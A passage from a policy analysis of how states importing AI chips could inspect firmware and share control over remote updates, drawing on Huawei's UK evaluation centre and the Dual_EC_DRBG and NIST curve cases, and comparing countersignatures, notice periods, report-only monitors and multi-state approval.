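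The centre was also applying a looser test than a reproducible build, called "binary equivalence", which allows two files to differ if someone can explain the differences. By the end of 2019 it had achieved this for eight builds, in a year when it evaluated 42 products. But each match was still a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue. Huawei supplied eight matching builds in 2020 and promised matches for every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

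The centre had more success reading the code. In one version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It could describe the equipment's faults in detail, and the NCSC could get Huawei to fix particular ones. The NCSC blamed the faults on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. But the board could not rule out a hidden backdoor, because one disguised as a mistake would have looked much like the hundreds of real mistakes.

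Security fixes needed checking too. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

Checking AI chip firmware might be easier because an importing state would have fewer products to examine than a national telephone network contains, but it might have much less time. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. If chips had 90-day licences that required the latest firmware, inspectors would have at most 90 days to examine a release before operators had to install it or lose the use of their chips. Better software tools would help inspectors read faster, but would not let them rebuild a file if the designer's process for building it was disorderly.

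The trial also depended on the United States, which neither made nor bought the equipment. In 2019 Washington put Huawei's British subsidiary on the Entity List, and the listing covered the centre because it was part of that subsidiary. A further rule in May 2020 threatened to stop Huawei from sending the centre equipment, designs and compiled software. The NCSC judged that its whole strategy for Huawei was unworkable while that threat lasted, and in November the centre moved to a separate company. The NCSC also warned that if Huawei built new equipment largely without American technology, the centre might never be able to gain confidence in it.

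In July 2020, before the centre's move, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* later set interim deadlines for operators. American sanctions were the immediate reason for the removal, and the oversight board never reported finding a deliberate backdoor. The government has since closed the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

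An importing state that wanted to inspect Nvidia's source code would depend even more on American decisions, because the US government could probably use its export controls to forbid Nvidia from showing the code to foreign inspectors.

### Public logs of signed updates

In 2019 the centre had to analyse five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four British operators. Huawei said the versions belonged to one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this. The centre therefore couldn't rely on what inspectors in other countries had found.

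It would have helped if the designer had recorded the hash of every update it signed in a public log that anyone could copy. Each entry in such a log depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so the designer can't remove or alter an old entry without outsiders noticing. Chrome and Safari already use logs like this to check the certificates that prove a website's identity. An operator could refuse any firmware that wasn't in the log, and a future chip could do so automatically.

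With a log, Malaysia could confirm that its operators had received the same file as operators in France. The two countries could then share the work of examining it, which would greatly help states that can't afford their own centre. A designer that made a special version for Malaysia would have to list it publicly or risk someone checking the log and finding it missing. Outsiders would need to compare their copies of the log, in case the designer showed different lists to different countries.

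But a log can't show what a file does. Everyone could receive the same firmware, and it could still read a chip's serial number or estimate its location, and apply a restriction only in certain countries. Only someone who read the code would find the rule. A designer could also restrict a chip through a licence or a changed setting without issuing new firmware, so the log would have to include those too.

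### Attestation of the installed version

A state that has examined version 7 can use attestation to check that its chips are running it. Nvidia currently sets the values that an attestation report has to match, but with reproducible builds the importing state could itself compute the correct hash from the source code.

Attestation would still depend on the chip to report its firmware accurately. If a designer built a chip to report version 7 while running something else, the false report would carry a genuine signature. Attestation also covers only the firmware, so it can't reveal a function built permanently into the circuits.

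Attackers can sometimes defeat the hardware that produces these reports. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers occasionally find serious flaws in such systems that someone could exploit without opening the chip. In April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. An importing state could reduce the risk of tampering by guarding its data centres, but this would not help if a chip was already set up to produce false reports when it arrived.

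### Examining a sample of chips

Inspectors have to examine a chip itself to find out whether it works as claimed. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a small random sample of finished flexHEG devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Inspectors would feed the sampled devices unusual inputs to see whether they behaved as they should, and would test whether they disabled themselves when tampered with. They would also compare detailed images of the chips with the approved design, although they might do the most expensive imaging on only some of the sample.

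Suppose someone has altered n chips in a large production run, and each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inspection. An altered chip escapes with probability 0.999, so all n escape with probability 0.999^n. The chance that inspectors examine at least one is therefore

1 − 0.999^n.

| Altered chips | Chance that all escape | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% |
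| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 95% |

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips. Their figure of 63% for 1,000 chips is the correct probability of catching at least one altered chip.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they missed half of the altered chips they examined, the chance of catching at least one in 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%.

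Sampling works best when the designer has altered every chip. If a European gigafactory bought 100,000 processors that had all been altered, any one it examined would contain the hidden function. If only 100 of them had been altered, sampling would be much weaker, because the gigafactory would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would be very expensive if the examination ruined them.

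Shutting down a data centre would probably take many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model. They also suggest assigning finished devices to customers at random. Someone who had altered 100 chips then couldn't make sure they all went to Malaysia.

Inspectors also need a trustworthy design to compare the images with, and Nvidia's designs are secret. Without one, they could still compare chips to find odd ones, but this would not expose a function present in all of them. Images of a chip also can't show what a later update will do. Inspection is mainly useful for giving a state reason to trust the hardware that runs the updates and reports their versions.

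### Two unexplained choices in cryptography

Inspectors who can see every part of a design may still not know why the designer chose a particular number. Two American cryptographic standards show how much this can matter.

In 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the National Security Agency (NSA) didn't explain how it had chosen them. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but it is practically impossible to work out the number from the result. The generator kept a secret number, s. It took its output from the point s × Q and its next secret number from s × P.

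Now suppose that whoever chose the points had started with Q, picked a number d, and set P = d × Q. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P.

Anyone who knew d could use one output to find the next secret number and predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard.

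Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor, while Aarne and Petrie describe it as speculation. Nobody has published d, but the mathematics and the leaks together make a strong case that there was a backdoor. No user could have proved that the points were safe.

The standard elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 came under similar suspicion. They protect much of the web, and each depends on a number made by hashing another number, called a seed. Anyone could repeat the hash, so the standard described the curves as generated "verifiably at random", as Valsorda recalls. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it might have tried many until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Repeating the hash couldn't rule this out, just as rebuilding firmware doesn't reveal why a programmer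 set a limit at a particular value.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This disproved the usual story that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023, had made them in 1997 by hashing a joke, perhaps about giving him and a colleague a raise, and had forgotten the exact words. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, dates from 16 August 1997.

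Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and worked out how much room it left for cheating. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed about 2^70 seeds to choose from. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it would have had only

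63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion, or about 2^30, choices.

That is about a trillion times too few. The one small puzzle left is why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the procedure produces.

For years the two cases looked much the same to an outsider, because in both an intelligence agency had supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard. The numbers were probably a backdoor in one case and innocent in the other. Most specialists already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. The answer also came late, since users are already preparing to replace the curves with post-quantum methods. Robinson adds in *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026) that people grew sceptical simply because nobody could remember how the NSA engineers had made the seeds.

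A chip designer could avoid the same trouble by recording its reasons when it makes each choice. If an update slowed clusters of more than 1,000 chips, for example, the designer would explain why it set the limit at 1,000 and how it tested the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie want countries that jointly design a flexHEG system to justify every choice this way, which would make it harder for any of them to secretly add a weakness.

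### Open designs and processors from rival blocs

Some security processors are already open to inspection. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs, the first for a security chip and the second for a block that companies can build into larger data-centre chips. Both are meant to establish a device's identity and check its firmware at start-up. Aarne and Petrie see them as promising models for flexHEG, but such projects usually have few resources.

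Anyone can study an open design, and Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The design would give inspectors a reference that they lack for Nvidia's hardware. Another possibility is to use chips with a uniform structure that engineers configure after manufacture, because irregularities should be easier to spot and the configuration can be public.

Even an open design could contain a subtle flaw that reviewers miss. Protection against physical tampering is especially hard to judge because engineers can't formally prove it correct, as they sometimes can with software. Aarne and Petrie think very suspicious states might accept only a new design that they helped create.

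If rival states can't agree on a design, each bloc could supply its own processor. In the simplest version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, everything would pass through both processors, which would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret function in one wouldn't work unless the other had it too. A country outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as it thought the blocs wouldn't collude.

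However, this arrangement lets either bloc stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the risk of sabotage and describe a version with three processors, in which the device follows any two that agree.

| Arrangement | Dishonest suppliers needed to stop the chip | Dishonest suppliers needed to apply a secret rule |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 1 | 2 |
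| Three, with a majority deciding | 2 | 2 |

Using two processors instead of one would not help an importing state that fears a shutdown, but using three would be a real improvement. The three would have to come from suppliers that were unlikely to cooperate with each other, and few countries could make such a processor.

All the suppliers would also need to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They give the example of duplication raising costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and don't think that would make the proposal unworkable. Updates would be harder too, because each supplier would have to write its own version and any difference in behaviour could lock the device. A mistake in the shared specification would still affect every processor.

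### How much of an AI chip this would cover

OpenTitan, Caliptra and duplicated processors would cover only a small but important part of a current AI chip. An open security processor could let inspectors see how the chip proves its identity and decides which firmware to start, but not what that firmware does once it is running.

An Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small control processors, according to Petrie and Aarne. These use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands, but using it doesn't make the circuits or firmware public, and the designs are generally proprietary. Some of the security code on these processors appears to have been formally verified, which means checked mathematically against its specification. An importing state would need to see both the proof and the specification to benefit from that verification. The circuits that do the AI calculations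 are also closed, as is much of the firmware on other parts of the board.

An importing state could partly compensate for this secrecy by controlling the data that enters and leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres can replace the network controller, which handles traffic between servers. Amazon already uses its own controllers with some of Nvidia's newest systems. A state could install controllers from a supplier it trusted and use them to block unexpected messages, which would help against surveillance and remote commands.

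A trusted controller couldn't stop the GPU's own firmware from slowing the chip down or switching it off, though. If Nvidia's firmware contained a timer that halted the chip on a certain date, the chip would halt no matter how many trusted processors surrounded it. To rule that out, an importing state would need to inspect the GPU's firmware and circuits, and Nvidia would have to allow the inspection.

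## Which amendment procedures would answer the importers' fears

Even good inspectors will miss things, so an importing state must also consider who has to agree to a rule change, how soon it takes effect, and what happens if somebody refuses. Designer-only signing lets one company decide all of this, while shared approval divides the decisions among several states. An importer could also ask for one of five simpler arrangements: optional updates, a signature of its own, advance notice, hardware that can only report, or a promise backed by compensation.

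### Declining, countersigning and waiting

With optional updates, the designer publishes a signed file and each operator installs it if and when it likes, as operators of ordinary Nvidia GPUs do now. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for hardware that only attests, because each report shows which rules the chip follows. Optional updates aren't enough for rules that every chip must obey, since operators could keep the old ones. The freedom to decline an update also gives operators little protection if the chip needs a licence that somebody else can refuse to issue.

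A countersignature makes the importing state's consent a technical requirement. The chip holds the designer's and the state's public keys and accepts only firmware that both have signed. Designs for data-centre chips already include something similar. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, for example, the manufacturer vouches for firmware and the device's owner authorises updates, through "dual signature verification of equal imposition". The header in CHIPS Alliance's documented file format contains the manufacturer's signatures and a public key for the owner.

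The owner would usually be a company, so a government that wanted the second signature would have to hold the owner's key or get designers to add a place for its own. It would also need to know who could replace that key. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes an open-source design in which either the chip's creator or its current owner can endorse a new owner's keys. If a designer could endorse a new owner without asking the importing state, the countersignature would give that state no protection.

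A notice period gives importers time instead of a veto. Expiring licences provide a little of this by accident, but an operator whose licence runs out tomorrow has only a day. To guarantee some notice, operators have to renew early. If licences last L days, operators renew every R days, and a new licence doesn't cancel the old one, they always have at least

L − R

days left. With 180-day licences and renewal every 90 days, that is at least 90 days. They would have the same margin if the designer stopped renewing altogether. So would a smuggler, whose chips could run for up to 180 days after the last renewal.

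### Reporting without restricting, and promises with a price

Report-only hardware measures a chip and signs reports about it, but cannot slow or stop it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes software for timed location checks this way, and says that a chip that had moved would go on computing exactly as before. But software can change, so only the wiring can give lasting assurance that the chip won't be slowed or stopped.

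If a monitor has less power over a chip, its reports may also be weaker evidence. Petrie and Aarne favour placing the monitor on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, where it can observe all of that data but could also block it. They also consider a replaceable management module away from that path, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

Aarne and Petrie expect that under an agreement based on reports, operators would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an unlawful demand. Other states could retaliate through trade or diplomacy, but not through the chip. A law that requires only reports gives weaker protection because legislators can extend it, as the first version of the Chip Security Act allowed for.

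The last arrangement leaves the chip alone and makes misuse expensive. In a treaty or contract, the home state promises not to order restrictions except on agreed grounds, and pays if it breaks the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski include remedies in the access guarantees they propose, but the amount is hard to set. Suppose a data centre rents out 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each and loses 60 days of business:

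20,000 × $2 × 24 × 60 = $57.6 million.

Compensating the operator for its losses would not deter a home state that expected a restriction to win it a trade concession worth billions. The compensation would have to exceed what the restriction was worth to the home state, which could be far more than the operator lost. The home state might also refuse to pay, so an importer would want the money in an account in a third country beforehand.

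A promise not to sign restrictions is also hard to check. Anyone can produce a signature to prove that a party signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds that party's key.

### How the procedures compare

The table shows how each procedure performs in five cases. Under designer-only signing, countersignatures and treaty promises, chips are assumed to need a 90-day licence from the designer, and each licence sets a minimum firmware version. With a countersignature, raising that minimum also requires the importer's consent. Under the notice period, chips need the 180-day licences described above. Chips with optional updates or report-only hardware need no licence. For shared approval, the importer is one of seven approvers, and four of them can extend the current rules.

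| Procedure | Restriction aimed at one importer | Refused licence or patch | Hidden function in a routine update | Coalition against one state | Urgent fix that someone vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer-only signing | takes effect within 90 days | chips stop; faults remain | goes in unchecked | not needed, as the home state can act alone | nobody has a veto |
| Optional updates | operator can decline | no licence to refuse; faults remain | goes in unless someone finds it first | can't change installed chips | each operator decides for its own chips |
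| Importer's countersignature | importer can block it | chips stop; faults remain | importer can block it if inspectors find it | importer can block it | only the importer's chips go unfixed |
| Notice period | at least 90 days' delay | at least 90 days' warning; faults remain | more time to find it | at least 90 days' delay | everyone waits, unless fixes are exempt |
| Report-only hardware | hardware can't apply it | no licence to refuse; faults remain | could spy but not restrict | could share reports but not restrict | each operator decides for its own chips |
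| Treaty promise with compensation | possible, at a price | possible, at a price | no claim until someone finds it | possible, and the coalition may not pay | nobody has a veto |
| Five of seven states sign | three states can block it | four refusals stop every state's chips; faults remain | three states can block it if they find it | five states can impose it | three states can block it for everyone |
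| All seven states sign | importer can block it | four refusals stop every state's chips; faults remain | any state can block it if it finds it | importer can block it | one state can block it for everyone |

The row for report-only hardware covers only the monitor. The designer still signs the GPU's own firmware, so a buyer would also need optional updates or a countersignature for that firmware.

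The countersignature gives the importing state little protection when the designer refuses a licence. The state can block new firmware, but it can't keep the old firmware running. Requiring more signatures on the licence would make this worse. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, might have to sign each licence, so that a thief with one stolen key couldn't issue licences. But if all of them have to sign, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing. Petrie's later off-switch paper also raises the possibility of requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use a chip.

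An importer needs a restriction to require everyone's signature but a licence to require only one. A single international authority wouldn't remove the problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes such an authority, which could grant or deny renewals based on current risk, compliance with safety rules or "legal status". A country under sanctions might well fail on legal status.

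If amendments require the importer's countersignature, the importer can block a change however many states support it. A vote of five states in seven gives weaker protection against a coalition, because five hostile states can outvote the importer. Unanimous approval works as well as a countersignature, as long as the importer is one of the approvers.

No procedure reliably catches a function hidden in an update. A state that countersigns the update without noticing the function is no safer than one that had no say, and it has also approved the update. A notice period may help more than a veto here because it gives the state time to read the code, and Britain's inspectors needed months or years with Huawei's.

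Designer-only signing works best for urgent fixes, since no foreign government can delay them. Unanimous approval works worst, because one state's refusal can leave everybody's chips exposed. With a countersignature, a state that refuses a fix mostly harms its own data centres, so it has less reason to threaten to refuse.

If the designer withholds a patch, faults stay in place under every procedure except the treaty promise, which at least penalizes refusal. A signature rule can block software but can't make anyone write it. OpenTitan partly solves this problem, because the owner signs its own bootloader and operating system kernel and could repair those parts itself. An importer could also ask the designer to leave its source code with a trustee abroad, who would release it if the patches stopped. The importer would then need engineers who could fix the code and a chip that accepted their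 signature.

### One restriction under three procedures

Suppose Washington wants to limit Malaysian data centres to clusters of 1,000 chips until Malaysia changes its trade policy. The chips run version 6 of their firmware. On 1 September Malaysian operators load 90-day licences, which run out on 30 November. On 1 October, under pressure from Washington, the designer signs version 7, which contains the limit.

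If updates need only the designer's signature, version 7 is already fully signed. The designer issues licences to Malaysian operators only for version 7 or later. The operators decline the update and keep using their chips for 60 days. On 30 November they must accept version 7's limit or lose the use of their chips, and rollback protection can prevent those that accept it from returning to version 6. By then Malaysia has had two months to negotiate, and both governments have known the deadline.

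If Malaysia has a countersignature, version 7 has one of the two signatures it needs. Malaysian inspectors find the limit, the government announces on 20 October that it won't sign, and the chips reject version 7. What happens on 30 November depends on the licences:

- If the designer alone sets the minimum version, its new licences require firmware that the chips won't accept. The chips stop, and Malaysia can restart them only by signing version 7.
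- If raising the minimum also takes Malaysia's signature, the designer can't require version 7. It can still refuse to issue any licences, and the chips stop.
- If Malaysia can sign renewals itself, or the chips need no licences, they keep running version 6 without the limit.

A countersignature on firmware alone would therefore give Malaysia a veto that the designer could get around within 60 days.

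Now suppose seven approvers must all sign a rule change: the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Brazil and a Southeast Asian bloc that includes Malaysia. There are no separate licences, but version 6 itself expires on 30 November. The United States and Japan sign version 7 on 1 October and the other five refuse, so it fails. It would have failed even if only the Southeast Asian bloc had refused.

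Extending version 6 requires signatures from four of the seven approvers. On 20 November, China, the European Union, India, Brazil and the bloc sign, so version 6 stays valid for another 90 days, until 28 February. Washington could have blocked the extension only if three other approvers had also refused to sign. All seven approvers' chips would then have locked down, including America's own, so refusing an extension is a poor way to put pressure on Malaysia alone.

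Malaysia's greatest risk is that the other members of its own bloc might outvote it in return for better access to chips. It would then depend on China or Brazil to reject the amendment.

Under all three procedures, Washington could still block Malaysia's next order of chips.

### Rivals, allies and small states

A rival that can make its own chips, such as China, would get little reassurance from a countersignature on an American chip, because an American company designed the circuit that checks it. Compensation would help even less, since the rival's main fear is losing its computing power in a crisis. Optional updates on isolated servers suit it better, because it can control both the network and the installation of updates. It would still worry about functions already in the chip.

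A rival such as China has more to offer in a reciprocal agreement than Malaysia does, because it could give the United States a say over Chinese chips in return for a say over American ones. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences. They wouldn't expect either side to do this regularly. The arrangement is intended to give the side that is behind enough leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. Even a rival may need foreign help with production. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

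An ally such as France has less reason to suspect sabotage and more reason to fear a sudden change of policy in Washington. A notice period and a treaty with compensation would address that fear quite well, and neither would delay security fixes much if the notice period exempted them. France could also ask that new restrictions require its countersignature, provided that it could renew its own licences. The best time to ask for these terms is before placing a large order, when the seller still wants the sale.

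A small state with no bargaining power could be unable to use a veto, because it would probably countersign an update if Washington made the next shipment depend on it. Optional updates may protect such a state better, since Washington would have to persuade each operator separately instead of getting everything it wanted from one ministry. Long notice and a baseline of permitted use would also help, because neither requires the state to win an argument over each update.

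A small state could also ask for the same firmware and licence terms as larger buyers such as France. A restriction on its chips would then affect France too, and France would object. The terms would have to rule out location-based limits, because identical firmware can behave differently in different countries.

Some proposed treaties would leave small states out. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Experts from member states would jointly revise the chips' security features, and states that couldn't buy normal chips might get chips with limited networking. An importer outside the agreement could therefore get useful chips but have no part in making the rules for them.

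### What the home state would give up

Washington's most practical objection is that these safeguards would weaken export enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. If the importing state can block changes or renew licences, the home state can't easily disable chips that later go missing.

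But a countersignature applies only to *changes*. The home state could openly put an anti-smuggling rule in the chip before the sale, such as a requirement that the chip work only within a certain distance of servers in Malaysia. The buyer could accept that rule or shop elsewhere, and afterwards neither government could alter it alone. This answers the objection for smuggling methods that the home state can foresee. To add rules against other methods later, the home state would need the importer's countersignature.

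Reports could partly serve the same purpose, because the home state can refuse new chips to a company that loses its old ones. That threat works on a cloud provider that plans to keep growing, but not on a front company set up for a single purchase.

The objection that fixes would be slower is easier to meet. The chip could accept an emergency update with only the designer's signature and remove it after 30 days unless the importer countersigned. The time limit would need to apply to every emergency update, because a chip can't check whether an update is a repair or a restriction and the designer could call anything urgent. If the designer were limited to two such updates a year, it could impose an unwanted restriction for at most 60 days a year. The chip would have to wait for the importer's signature before raising its minimum firmware version, because otherwise rollback protection would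 block the return to the old firmware. An importer that refused to sign a security fix would get the old flaw back when the update expired.

A countersignature could also give a foreign government a veto over updates in American-owned data centres on its territory. Letting the owner of each data centre hold the second key would avoid this and stop the importing government from using the veto against its own companies, although Washington might find a company easier to pressure than a government.

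The objection that the home state would lose bargaining power has no complete answer, because a government that wants to be able to coerce its customers will count every safeguard as a loss. But the United States has no documented power to change ordinary Nvidia GPUs against an operator's will, so for now it would mostly be giving up a power it would first have to build. It would also keep its control over future sales. Importers who fear remote changes have a reason to buy Chinese chips or build their own. In its July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, the U.S. House of Representatives said that American technology should "serve as the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". Customers are more likely to accept American technology in that role if they can refuse a restriction.

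The home state might still accept safeguards for an ally but refuse them to a rival. Petrie argued in 2024 that licences might let companies sell chips to customers export rules would otherwise exclude, because the regulator could later stop the chips from working. Washington's willingness to sell would then depend on the power the buyer fears. An exporter and a rival could both reasonably prefer no sale, whereas an ally can already buy the chips and would be asking only for better terms.

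### What present chips allow

An importing state could adopt a kind of countersignature now, without changing the chips. Since operators install their own firmware, a government could forbid them to install any release its inspectors hadn't approved. This would work as long as operators obeyed and their chips needed no licence.

Making current Nvidia chips enforce the second signature would be much harder. Their permanent start-up code checks only for Nvidia's signature, so the check for a second one would have to be in firmware that Nvidia can replace. Anyone able to install a later release signed by Nvidia could remove that check.

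Optional updates already exist, and governments could start negotiating notice periods and compensation now. Location reporting could be available almost as soon. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that timed checks could locate a chip to within about 50 miles with only a software update, and quotes Nvidia as calling such software "technically feasible to develop".

Reports could also cover how much work a chip does. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cruder method that could start immediately, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

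Firmware could add licensing to current chips fairly quickly. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six, and thought the work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some GPUs in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it was doing. The same firmware could hold several states' keys, so that a licence from any of those states would work, but Nvidia could remove the keys in a later release.

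Current chips may also be able to accept only a limited number of licences. To stop operators from reusing a licence, a chip could permanently change one bit of its fuse memory for each licence, but Petrie thinks it might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. Weekly licences would use up 60 bits in 14 months, while 90-day licences would take almost 15 years. The limited memory is therefore a reason to issue longer licences, which also give importers more notice.

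Shared approval, a countersignature that the designer can't remove, and a monitor that can't control the chip all need new hardware. If designers built them into the chip, importers would wait roughly four to eight years, as they would for built-in off-switches.

Adding a separate processor to existing servers could be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million that would replace the network card and put the equipment in an enclosure that reveals tampering. They think such an enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and that designing an open processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

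A group of importing states could afford this themselves and wouldn't need to design an AI chip, but they would need substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators to install it. Even then, Nvidia alone would still sign the firmware inside the GPU.
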